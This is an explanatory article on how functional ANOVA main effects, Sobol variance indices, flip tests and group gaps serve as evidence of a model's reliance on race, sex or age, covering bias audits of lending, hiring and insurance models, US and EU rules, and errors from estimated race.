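# Functional ANOVA main effects as evidence of a model's reliance on sensitive attributes

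## The audit question and the ideas it needs

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) expresses a predictive model as a sum of simpler parts: a constant, a main effect for each input on its own, and interactions for inputs that act in combination. People who audit models for bias use main effects, and related measures of how much each input matters, to check whether a model that scores loan or job applicants relies on sensitive attributes such as race, sex or age. A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic on which decisions should not depend, or may depend only within limits.

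Suppose an auditor computes the main effect of race in a lender's model and finds that it is close to zero. That result alone does not show that the model is free of race. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) proposes that an operator can drop sensitive inputs, or set them to a fixed value, if their share of the importance in an algorithmic decision is small enough. Its measure of importance divides the variance of the output among inputs and groups of inputs. The measure includes interactions and does not assume that the inputs are independent, so a small value is better evidence than a small main effect. But fixing the race input does not change the postcode input, which may still carry information about race into the model's decisions.

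The difficulty is worse with main effects, because very different models can have a main effect of race close to zero. A model might not use race in any form. It might have no race input but mark down applicants from certain postcodes. Or it might mark Black applicants up for one kind of loan and down for another, so that the adjustments cancel in the average. The auditor needs a way to tell these models apart.

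### Correlation, main effects and interactions

Here, a model is a function that takes a list of features, such as income, savings and years in the current job, and returns a number, such as a predicted chance of repayment. The lender may then use a cut-off to turn the number into a yes or a no. This definition covers both a hand-built scorecard and a language model that takes a résumé and returns a rating.

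Two features are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together across the population. For example, older applicants tend to have longer credit histories. This correlation is a property of the population and doesn't depend on any model.

A main effect concerns the model. Take the average prediction at each age, with the other features averaged out, and see how far it rises above or falls below the overall average. That curve is the main effect of age. (How to do the averaging when age goes along with half the other features is a real problem, and it has more than one defensible answer.)

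Two features interact in a model when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. If a degree adds ten points to the score of both men and women, sex and education do not interact. If it adds fifteen points for men and five for women, they do interact, even though the average benefit is still ten when there are equal numbers of men and women.

*Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) points out that neither correlation nor interaction implies the other, though people often confuse them. Male and female applicants may differ greatly in education while the model treats a degree identically for both. The model may also treat a degree very differently for men and women in a population where education and sex are unrelated.

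### Three routes from an attribute to a decision

*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) separates a feature's influence on a model's output into direct, "bouncing" and joint contributions. Bouncing influence reaches the output through another feature.

Direct use is the clearest case: the output changes when only the sensitive attribute changes. In the formula that Bénesse and colleagues use, f = x₁ + x₂, with the two features independent, changing x₁ changes the output even when x₂ stays fixed. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) describes a lending experiment in which researchers gave language models pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the stated race, and recorded the difference in the recommended interest rate. They ran the models in deterministic mode, so chance variation could not explain a difference. On the simplest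 prompt, the model Command R favoured the Black applicants, which is direct use of race, as the reverse would have been.

A proxy is a feature that is not itself sensitive but is statistically associated with a sensitive attribute. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as familiar examples, and adds that several features can together form a proxy even when none of them is one alone. A model shows proxy dependence when its output varies with the sensitive attribute because the model uses features associated with that attribute. In an example from Bénesse and colleagues, x₂ equals a multiple of the sensitive attribute x₁ plus random noise, and the model is f = x₂. People with different values of x₁ get systematically different outputs even though x₁ is not in the formula.

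In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest Operations, a student loan lender, had scored applicants partly on their school's "Cohort Default Rate", a federal measure of how often an institution's borrowers default (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). According to the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the rate contributed to a subscore in the refinancing model until September 2017, and applicants with higher total scores got better interest rates. The office alleged that the variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest denied the allegations but settled.

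Another part of the same settlement shows that whether a rule uses an attribute directly or through a proxy depends on which attribute the auditor has in mind. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically declined applicants who did not have at least a green card. This rule used immigration status directly, but it was a proxy for national origin, which the Attorney General's complaint concerned.

A proxy in the data can do harm only when a model uses it, and some proxies are legitimate predictors. Sharma gives the example of the length of a credit history, which helps predict repayment but also correlates with age. Proxies can matter a great deal in ordinary datasets. Bénesse and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult data, which covers 48,842 people and is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They found that an important part of the influence of sex on the classifier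 came through other features.

The last route is the joint one, where the attribute matters in combination with another feature. Suppose f = x₁ × x₂, where the two features are independent and each has an average of zero. Neither feature has any effect when taken alone, but together they determine the output completely. Bénesse and colleagues point out that a model can therefore have equal average outcomes by sex, and equal average outcomes by ethnicity, even though the combination of the two fully determines the outcome.

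*Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) took 332,044 job advertisements from India's national employment portal and asked language models which of two equally qualified candidates, Mr. X or Ms. X, should get an interview. Llama-3.1, a model from Meta, picked the woman for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal-care jobs. The researchers then adjusted each model's cut-off until women received half of all the recommendations. This removed the effect of sex on the overall average, but women and men were still recommended for different occupations. About a quarter of the women whom Llama-3.1 recommended would have had to change occupation to match the spread of the men, as would about 38% of those recommended by Gemma, a Google model.

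The other feature can be a second sensitive attribute. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) used résumés with names that signal race and sex. It found that OpenAI's GPT gave Black women a hiring probability 1.7 percentage points higher than that of otherwise similar white men. White women were 1.4 points above white men, and Black men were 1.4 points below. Being Black therefore lowered a man's probability by 1.4 points and raised a woman's by 0.3. An auditor who gave the sexes equal weight would report a race effect of about half a point against Black applicants, which is not the effect for either sex. The researchers report a similar pattern for five leading models in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*.

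A group defined by several attributes can receive the lowest ratings without any interaction between those attributes. The title of *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a joint effect, but separate deductions for being white, being male and lacking a degree would add up to put the same group at the bottom. There is an interaction only if the size of one deduction depends on the other attributes. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job seekers and rate their interest in advertisements, then tested for an interaction between race and gender. For advertisements with subtly exclusionary wording, Black personas gave the lowest scores, 6.80 out of 10 for women and 6.78 for men, and the test found no evidence of an interaction.

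### A small model with all three routes

Two inputs are enough to hold everything described so far. Let A be the sensitive attribute and Z a proxy for it. Each takes the value −1 or +1, and each value is equally common among applicants. Write r for the correlation between A and Z. The score is

f = aA + bZ + cAZ

It may help to picture A as membership of one of two racial groups and Z as an address in one of two halves of a city. When r = 0, each group lives in both halves in equal numbers. When r = 0.6, A and Z have the same sign for 80% of applicants, and when r = 1 the address is a perfect copy of race. Only four kinds of applicant exist:

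| Applicant | Share of all applicants | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A = +1, Z = +1 | (1 + r)/4 | a + b + c |
| A = +1, Z = −1 | (1 − r)/4 | a − b − c |
| A = −1, Z = +1 | (1 − r)/4 | −a + b − c |
| A = −1, Z = −1 | (1 + r)/4 | −a − b + c |

The coefficient a is the number of points the model adds or subtracts for race itself, whatever the applicant's address. An applicant with A = +1 gains a points, and one with A = −1 loses a points.

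The coefficient b is the number of points a person's address adds to or subtracts from their score. Two neighbours of different races gain or lose the same number of points, but if the racial groups are concentrated in different halves of the city, members of one group will gain points more often than members of the other.

The coefficient c applies to the combination of A and Z. An applicant gains c points when A and Z have the same sign and loses c points when their signs differ. If c is positive, for example, this term adds c points for applicants in the Z = +1 half who have A = +1 and subtracts c points for those who have A = −1.

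The values a, b and c are properties of the model, while r is a property of the applicants. If a lender uses the same model in a more segregated city, only r changes. Real models have many more inputs, groups of unequal size and overlapping proxies, but in this example an auditor can work out every answer exactly and check whether a given method recovers it.

### The flip test and the group gap

A flip test changes only the sensitive attribute in the model's input and records how far the output moves. The group gap is the difference between the average predictions for two groups defined by the sensitive attribute. If a bank's software gives loans to 30% of applicants under 40 and 40% of those over 40, the group gap for age is ten percentage points. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) uses both ideas for yes-or-no decisions and calls them causal discrimination and group discrimination.

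The group gap and the flip test can disagree because the gap is an average, so a model that favours a group in some cases and penalizes it in others can have no gap even though flipping the attribute changes many individual outputs. The gap also includes the effect of every other feature on which the groups differ, so a model without the attribute as an input passes the flip test automatically but may still have a large gap.

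Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found cancellation on a large scale in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They tested each of fourteen language models on 24,024 pairs of résumés that differed only in the name, one distinctively Black and one distinctively white. GPT-5.4-mini's callback rates for the two groups differed by 0.14 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Yet the model gave different answers within 1,775 pairs (7.4%), calling back only the white name in 871 and only the Black name in 904. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports a similar name swap on mortgage decisions with almost the same gap, 0.13 points, but the decision differed in only 22 of 1,500 pairs (about 1.5%). An auditor who saw only the gaps could not tell that swapping the name changed a much larger share of decisions in the first system.

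Without same-race swaps for comparison, we can't tell how many of the flips behind the 7.4% are due to race. A name conveys more than race, so swapping one white name for another might also have changed some answers.

Home lending is the standard example of a gap that could arise without direct use of race. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) reports that lenders in New York State denied 9.5% of white and 17.0% of Black applicants for conventional purchase mortgages in 2022. The Black applicants had lower average incomes ($143,600 against $204,500) and sought to borrow a larger share of the home's value (86.7% against 79.0%). A model that scored only income and loan size would very likely produce some gap. We can't tell from the denial rates alone how much of the actual gap arose this way.

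The flip test has its own weakness, because it can require inputs that match no real person. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, work with a German credit dataset that contains no single woman borrowing to buy a car, so being single and wanting a car loan is together a proxy for being male. Flipping the sex of such an applicant makes the model score a kind of person who is absent from the data. Sonna and Grastien prove that whenever a proxy like this exists, two models can make the same decision for every real applicant while only one of them fails the flip test. When a model fails, it is therefore worth checking whether anyone could submit the application that caused the failure.

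## What bias audits must show, and where attribution summaries are used

US discrimination law distinguishes two claims, disparate treatment and disparate impact. The flip test and the group gap can disagree, so an auditor has to identify which claim is at issue before choosing a method.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, by using either the characteristic itself or a stand-in chosen for that purpose. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification. The US Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). In lending, regulators long accepted a practice with a disproportionate effect only if it met a legitimate business need that a less disparate practice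 could not meet as well.

When a lender is accused of treating applicants differently based on the sensitive attribute A itself, the statistical question is whether the model uses A directly. The two-input model f = aA + bZ + cAZ does so unless a and c are both zero. It is harder to prove that the lender used Z as a stand-in for A. Statistics can show that the model uses Z and that Z is associated with A, but not why the lender included Z. To establish that, an auditor needs design documents or a record of the alternatives the developers rejected.

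Disparate impact concerns how far apart the groups' average outcomes are across the population. Suppose a and c are zero, b is 5 and the correlation r is 0.6. In the group with A = +1, 80% of applicants gain five points for their address and 20% lose five, so the group averages +3. The other group averages −3. The gap is six points, although flipping A changes nobody's score. Whether the lender can justify the gap depends on how well the address predicts repayment and on whether another variable would predict it about as well with a smaller gap, and the main effect of race doesn't help determine either.

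### What the rules require in December 2026

US credit law now focuses mainly on a model's inputs and on the reasons for refusals. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, bar lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. From 1977 Regulation B also recognised an "effects test", its name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, has now removed that test. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April, adds a sentence stating that the test does not apply. A summary by the law firm Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), gives 21 July as the effective date and notes that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement.

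The CFPB argued that the Act's text refers only to discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic and never to effects. Opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate report that left courts and agencies free to look at effects. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Act covers them. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to reverse the change, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. This is the second such suit, according to the headline of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Lenders can't ignore the group gap in the meantime, because disparate-impact liability survives under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* stresses.

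Regulation B still restricts inputs in two ways. First, a credit-scoring system may not use any protected characteristic except age as a variable, and it may not count an elderly applicant's age against them. Second, a lender may not use neutral criteria as proxies designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disfavouring a group. The school default rate in the Earnest case would be a problem under this standard only if the lender had intended that effect, whereas intention would not matter under a disparate-impact standard.

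The CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B still requires a creditor to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, but does not specify how many. The CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that this duty also covers creditors who use complex algorithms. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but this did not change the regulation, and the 2026 rule does not amend the section on reasons.

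The EU AI Act classes recruitment systems as high risk and requires transparency and human oversight for them (Barach, 2026, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*). Its high-risk list also includes credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance. The Act mainly requires explanations and evidence about data, and it sets no maximum gap between groups. Providers must examine their training data for possible biases, and people significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied most of these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, so an auditor should check the operative date in the current text.

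New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an annual independent audit of group outcomes. Barach explains that the audit must report selection rates and impact ratios. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75, which is below 0.8, the traditional warning line in US practice. The audit does not require information about how the model reached its scores, and it could miss the sorting by occupation that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found.

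In insurance, Colorado has come closest to prescribing a bias test. Its 2021 law, SB21-169, prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, describe the draft test that the state's insurance division released for life insurers in September 2023. An insurer would estimate each applicant's race from name and address, then regress approvals and premiums on the estimate while controlling for policy type, face amount, age, gender and tobacco use. The insurer would look for the inputs that contribute to a gap between groups only if the gap was statistically significant and above a set size.

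In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers offered an alternative draft whose regression also controls for the model's output. The regression then compares premiums only among applicants with the same score, so it cannot detect whether one group receives lower scores. New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, from July 2024, encourages insurers to look for disproportionate adverse effects and lets them choose the statistical method.

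A rule that only requires insurers to omit the sensitive attribute can leave the people it is supposed to protect paying too much. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2025), in *A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates*, studied about 768,000 insured vehicles in Québec, with low credit score as the sensitive attribute. They compared the most accurate premium that ignores credit score with one that controls for it, so that the other variables cannot stand in for it. Ignoring credit score might give most policyholders a modest discount, but a vulnerable minority could pay 15–30% too much.

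### Three ways auditors read attributions

An attribution assigns part of a model's output to each input. In 2016 Datta, Sen and Zick proposed measures of input influence for transparency reports that could accompany, for example, a credit decision. Such measures are suited to meeting a duty to give reasons for a decision. Auditors also use attributions as evidence of bias, usually those from SHAP, which divides a single prediction among the inputs using Shapley values from cooperative game theory.

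In the simplest use of attribution summaries, an auditor computes SHAP values for every applicant, averages their absolute values for each feature and ranks the features by that average. If sex ranks near the top, the model probably uses it, but a low rank is much weaker evidence that sex doesn't affect decisions, because a small contribution can still decide the outcome for applicants close to the cut-off.

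Barach ran into this problem while building a hiring-audit tool. An early version scored each decision by the share of total attribution size that fell on protected features. The test used Adult census records and treated an income above $50,000 as a decision to advance the candidate. Barach set each person's sex, race and age group to the privileged value, kept the other features fixed and recorded whether the decision changed. The attribution share predicted those changes worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.265 against 0.5. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen changed decision gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. A candidate far below the cut-off could have a large protected share even though the decision would not change, while a small contribution could change the decision for someone near the cut-off.

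The size of the score change under the same intervention reached an AUC of 0.963. The comparison favors this measure because the intervention also supplied the ground-truth labels. The failure of the attribution share is still informative, at least for finding individual decisions that depended on sex, race or age.

Auditors also read plots of the main effect, usually partial dependence plots. To find the plot's height at age 50, the auditor sets everyone's age to 50, leaves their other features alone and averages the model's predictions. Regulation B's rule on age matches such a plot unusually closely. If the curve for a credit score drops among applicants aged 62 or over, the regulation's threshold for "elderly", the lender would need to explain the drop. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the model ignores age, because the effects of an interaction can cancel out in the average.

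Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, simulated hiring data with this kind of interaction. Their 2,000 job seekers gained experience with age at different rates depending on gender, and greater age raised the chance of an interview for one gender and lowered it for the other. They compared curves averaged over everyone with separate curves for each group. If, for example, each year of age added one percentage point to the chance of an interview for one gender and subtracted one for the other, with equal numbers of each, the averaged curve would be flat and only the separate curves would show the effect of age.

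The simulation also had a selection problem. Only 23% of one gender applied, against 63% of the other, so roughly 70% of the applicants came from one gender. With the same model and the same hypothetical slopes, the averaged curve for applicants would no longer be flat but would change by about 0.4 points a year, in the direction of the larger group's slope.

The last common use is to break down a gap between two groups by feature. An auditor computes SHAP values for everyone and, for each feature, subtracts one group's average from the other's. These differences add up to the gap in the model's average output. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, in the SHAP documentation, works through a simulated credit-underwriting example.

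Such a split can point to the variable behind most of a gap, which is roughly what Colorado's second stage would need. It can also expose contributions that cancel. If income adds five points to the gap and postcode removes five, the total is zero, but the model is still treating the groups' features differently. A large share for postcode does not prove that postcode stands in for race, however. The groups may differ in postcode for reasons that predict repayment, and the split can't be used to check this.

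### The objection from Hansen and Loftus

Hansen and Loftus doubt that explanations of this kind can support a valid audit when the auditor can only submit inputs and record outputs. A plot covers only the variables that a model takes as inputs, so if a lender removes race, the auditor can't draw a curve for it, even if the model uses postcodes as a proxy for race. Averaging over the remaining inputs can hide interactions, as well as effects that pass through an intermediate variable such as experience. The plot also depends on the data used to draw it. If past discrimination kept some people from applying, a sample of applicants will underrepresent them, and the curve may not describe a causal relationship. They add that misleading plots are more dangerous because plots are persuasive.

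They focus on partial dependence plots and closely related methods, and leave SHAP and other methods to future work. But their broader conclusion casts doubt on every explanation method that relies only on inputs and outputs, which goes beyond their examples.

Much of the trouble comes from relying on a single plot. An auditor who can query the model can also run flip tests, draw separate curves for each group and measure interactions. If group membership is available from another source, the auditor can compare outcomes even when the model has no race input. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023), for example, compares how the non-protected features of people in different groups interact with a trained model. None of these methods requires access to the model's internal structure.

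The reply succeeds for direct use of an attribute. Whether a score changes when only the sex input changes is a fact about the model, so an auditor can test it on any application they can submit and does not need a causal theory of hiring. For disparate impact, an auditor can establish the gap with queries and a representative sample, but not whether the business has a good reason for it. Queries also cannot show who never applied or why someone chose a variable. Hansen and Loftus are right on those points, and an auditor needs evidence from outside the model.

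### When race is itself an estimate

The reply also depended on the auditor knowing who belongs to which group. US lenders usually don't know this, because Regulation B generally prohibits them from collecting data on applicants' race for credit other than mortgages. Investigators therefore estimate it, as regulators did in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics disputed whether those estimates were reliable enough to support the legal claims.

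The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For a person with surname s who lives in area g, it computes the probability of each race r as

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r)

The first factor is the share of people with that surname who belong to race r. The second is the share of all people of race r who live in the area. Suppose 60% of people with a surname are white and 40% are Black, and a Black person is five times as likely as a white person to live in the area. The weights are 0.6 × 1 for white and 0.4 × 5 for Black, so the estimated probability that the person is Black is 2.0/2.6, or 77%. A later version, BIFSG, adds a factor for the first name. Auditors then often assign each person to the most probable group.

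Xin and colleagues tested how this affects a regression audit. They took 1,851,858 licensed drivers from North Carolina's voter file, which records self-reported race, and assigned each the average car-insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and gender. The premiums were quotes for a standard driver with a clean record, so race could affect them only through those three variables.

Of the people whom BIFSG labelled Black, 73.9% had reported being Black. This figure is easy to confuse with the share of Black voters whom the method labelled Black, which was about 65% based on the study's counts. The method labelled another 32% of Black voters white.

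These errors turn each group's estimated average into a mixture of groups. Xin and colleagues show that the expected coefficient for a label is the average of the true group effects, weighted by the actual make-up of the people who carry the label. By self-report, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters did. More than a fifth of the people labelled Black were white, and the mixture under that label averages $2.08 above the white baseline. The people labelled white include some members of other groups, so their mixture averages $0.37 above it. Mixing alone therefore reduces the gap from $2.66 to $1.71, or by about a third.

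When the researchers regressed the actual premiums on the labels, however, the estimated gap for Black voters was larger than the true one:

| Group | Self-reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Labels from BIFSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

*Monthly premium above that of white voters, without controls.*

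After adjustment for age, gender and the income, poverty and unemployment of the ZIP code, the gap for Black voters still differed between self-report ($1.74) and label ($2.27). For Asian voters, the two figures were almost identical.

The labels inflate the gap because their errors depend on where people live. A Black resident of a mostly white ZIP code is more likely to be labelled "white", so the people labelled Black come disproportionately from mostly Black areas. Premiums also depend on ZIP code, so the measured effect of race includes some of the effect of living in an area with high premiums.

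In the earlier example of the two-input model, the score is 5Z and the true gap is six points. Suppose the auditor guesses race from address alone and is right for 80% of applicants. Everyone labelled +1 then scores +5 and everyone labelled −1 scores −5, so the measured gap is ten points. If the score is 5A instead, the true gap is ten points and the measured gap is six. The same labels therefore overstate the gap when the model uses address and understate it when the model uses race directly.

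Xin and colleagues also prove that misclassification always shrinks the measured differences between groups when the errors in each direction balance. They describe the errors between Black and white voters as comparatively balanced, but the method labelled 140,072 Black voters white and 82,036 white voters Black, so the theorem's condition is met only roughly here. The mixing formula doesn't require balanced errors. The premiums are averages for a standard driver rather than prices these voters paid, and the study covers 100 ZIP codes in one state, so the size of the distortion may differ in other markets.

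An auditor who uses SHAP to split a group gap has the same problem, because the group averages come from the same labels. The best remedy is self-reported race, possibly held by a trusted third party that runs the comparison without passing the data to the company. A smaller sample with both self-reported and estimated race would at least let the auditor measure the errors in the estimates, including whether they vary by neighbourhood. US lenders have little official guidance. Some asked the CFPB to confirm in its 2026 rule that they may keep using estimated race to check their own compliance, but the agency declined to address the question in the regulation.

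## Computing main effects and interactions when features are independent

Main effects are easiest to compute when features are independent, meaning that knowing one of an applicant's features doesn't help predict the others. Few real datasets have independent features, and correlated features need a different method. But the standard definitions and proofs assume independence, and even with independent features, a model can use race directly while the main effect of race is zero.

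The method is much older than machine learning. According to *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (2012), Fisher and Mackenzie introduced the analysis of variance in 1923 for experiments in which each factor takes a few fixed values. Hoeffding's *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948) extended the idea to general functions of independent random inputs, as part of a study of statistics such as rank correlations. In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990), Sobol' proved a decomposition theorem for mathematical models and proposed estimating the influence of any group of inputs by random sampling.

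### The procedure

Take a model f(x₁, x₂) with two features. Write m₁(x₁) for the average prediction over all values of the second feature, with the first fixed at x₁, and define m₂(x₂) in the same way for the second feature. Start with the overall average, f₀. Then subtract it from each one-feature average, and let the interaction be whatever is left:

f₁(x₁) = m₁(x₁) − f₀

f₂(x₂) = m₂(x₂) − f₀

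f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, x₂) − f₀ − f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂)

Suppose a hiring model starts everyone at 50 points and adds 15 for a man's degree but only 5 for a woman's. Half the applicants are women, and half of each sex have degrees.

| | No degree | Degree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 65 | 57.5 |
| Women | 50 | 55 | 52.5 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | 55 |

The constant is 55. The main effect of sex is +2.5 for men and −2.5 for women, and the main effect of education is +5 with a degree and −5 without. For a man with a degree, these add up to 55 + 2.5 + 5 = 62.5. The model gives him 65, so his interaction term is +2.5. It is also +2.5 for women without degrees, and −2.5 for the other two groups.

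With three features there are three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. Let m₁₂(x₁, x₂) be the average prediction over the third feature, with the first two fixed. Then

f₁₂ = m₁₂ − f₁ − f₂ − f₀

f₁₂₃ = f − f₁₂ − f₁₃ − f₂₃ − f₁ − f₂ − f₃ − f₀

Substituting the averages back in gives a version with alternating signs:

f₁₂₃ = f − m₁₂ − m₁₃ − m₂₃ + m₁ + m₂ + m₃ − f₀

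The same pattern continues for any number of features, and *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. A model with n features has 2ⁿ components, counting the constant, so one with 20 features has more than a million. That is too many to inspect individually, which is one reason auditors tend to plot only the main effects.

### Why the components need a constraint

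Without further rules, a model has infinitely many decompositions. You can add 10 to the constant and subtract 10 from the main effect of sex without changing any prediction. As *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) points out, you can also move the entire main effect of sex into the interaction between sex and education, because that interaction can be any function of the two features.

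This freedom is awkward for an audit. The small model with a = b = c = 1 is

f = A + Z + AZ

but simple algebra turns it into

f = −1 + (A + 1)(Z + 1)

A has a coefficient of 1 in the first version and no term of its own in the second, so a lender using the second could truthfully write in the model's documentation that the formula contains no separate adjustment for race. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, use this kind of rewriting to show that choosing other numbers in the brackets can give a feature any coefficient.

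Their other example uses yes-or-no features. One model gives a point to applicants with a degree *and* experience, and another to applicants with a degree *or* experience. When half of applicants have each feature, the two models have identical main effects, and their interactions follow the same checkerboard pattern with opposite signs, even though they look like two different kinds of interaction.

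The usual fix is to require every component to average to zero over each of its own features, whatever values its other features take. The product (A + 1)(Z + 1) violates this requirement because it averages 2 over the two values of A when Z = +1. The interaction in the hiring example satisfies it because +2.5 and −2.5 cancel in each row and column.

To see that the rule leaves only one possible decomposition, suppose someone proposes

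f = g₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + g₁₂(x₁, x₂)

and every component obeys the rule. Average both sides over both features. Everything on the right except g₀ disappears, so g₀ must be the overall average f₀. Now fix x₁ and average over x₂ only. This removes g₂ and g₁₂, which leaves m₁(x₁) = g₀ + g₁(x₁). So g₁ must be m₁ − f₀, the main effect from the procedure above, and by the same argument g₂ must be m₂ − f₀. Nothing remains for g₁₂ except the leftover.

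The leftover f₁₂ must also satisfy the rule. Averaging it over x₂ gives m₁ − f₀ − f₁ − 0, which is zero by the definition of f₁, and averaging over x₁ works the same way. The procedure therefore always produces the only valid decomposition.

Lengerich and colleagues also turn the rule into an algorithm for models that are already tables of effects, as many scorecards are. The algorithm subtracts the average of each row of an interaction table from that row and adds it to the main effect of the row's feature, then does the same for the columns. Finally, it moves any average left in the main effects into the constant. Predictions never change, because every amount subtracted from one component is added to another. A single pass is enough when all combinations of values are equally common. On several real datasets, the algorithm changed the effects a lot, and the new effects sometimes contradicted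 the old ones. An auditor who receives such tables from a developer should run the algorithm before interpreting them.

### Splitting the variance

Under independence the components are also orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different components averages to zero. For f₁ and f₂, independence makes the average of the product equal to the product of the averages, and both averages are zero. For f₁ and f₁₂, f₁ is constant when x₁ is held fixed, and f₁₂ averages to zero over x₂, so their product does too. This holds at every value of x₁, so it holds overall. When features are correlated, the argument for f₁ and f₂ fails most obviously, since the two may then rise and fall together.

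Orthogonality lets us split up the variance V of the predictions. V is the average of (f − f₀)², which is the average of (f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂)². When we multiply out the square, all the cross terms average to zero, leaving

V = V₁ + V₂ + V₁₂

where V₁ is the variance of f₁, and so on. In the hiring example, sex contributes 6.25, education 25 and their interaction 6.25, which add up to 37.5.

The first-order index of a feature is the share of the variance that comes from its main effect. The total index is the share from every component that contains the feature:

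first-order index of x₁ = V₁ / V

total index of x₁ = (V₁ + V₁₂) / V

With three features, the numerator of the total index for the first feature is V₁ + V₁₂ + V₁₃ + V₁₂₃. For sex in the hiring model, the first-order index is 6.25/37.5, or about 17%, and the total index is 12.5/37.5, or about 33%. The main effect therefore omits half of the variance that involves sex. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, credit Homma and Saltelli with introducing the total index.

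Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, warns against ranking features by their first-order indices when these sum to much less than 1. In one example, a product of eight one-variable functions, two inputs have first-order indices of 0.329 each and the other six have 0.021 each. The indices sum to about 0.78, so plots of all eight main effects would still leave out more than a fifth of the variance. If a developer supplies only main-effect plots, this sum quickly shows how much of the model's variance they cover.

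### A zero main effect with direct use

When r = 0 in the small model f = aA + bZ + cAZ, race and address are unrelated and all four kinds of applicant are equally common. The overall average score is zero. Applicants with A = +1 score a + b + c or a − b − c, which averages to a, and those with A = −1 average −a, so the main effect of A is aA. Similarly, the main effect of Z is bZ and the interaction is cAZ, so the original formula already satisfies the constraint.

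The variance is a² + b² + c², so for A

first-order index = a² / (a² + b² + c²)

total index = (a² + c²) / (a² + b² + c²)

When a = b = 0 and c = 1, the model is f = AZ. The main effect and first-order index of A are both zero, and the two groups have the same average score. But changing A moves every applicant's score by 2, either from +1 to −1 or from −1 to +1, and the total index of A is 1, the highest possible value.

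The total index picks this up because it is a kind of averaged flip test. Sobol′ proves that V times the total index equals half the average squared change in the prediction when you redraw one feature at random and keep the rest. If A takes two equally common values, the redrawn value differs from the original only half the time, so

V × total index of A = ¼ × average squared change from flipping A

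In the small model, a flip changes the score by 2(a + cZ), up to sign. The mean squared change is 4(a² + c²), and a quarter of that is a² + c², as expected.

The same flips give the main effect. Each applicant's score with A = +1 minus their score with A = −1 averages 2a, which is the difference between the main effect's values at A = +1 and A = −1. These differences keep their signs, so gains at some addresses cancel losses at others. Morris's screening method, which changes one input at a time and averages the results, has the same problem, and Kucherenko and Iooss report that a later version takes absolute values to prevent the cancellation. In the name-swap test of GPT-5.4-mini, the signed changes averaged 0.14 percentage points, but the squared changes averaged 7.4%, because each changed decision counts as 1 when squared, whatever its direction.

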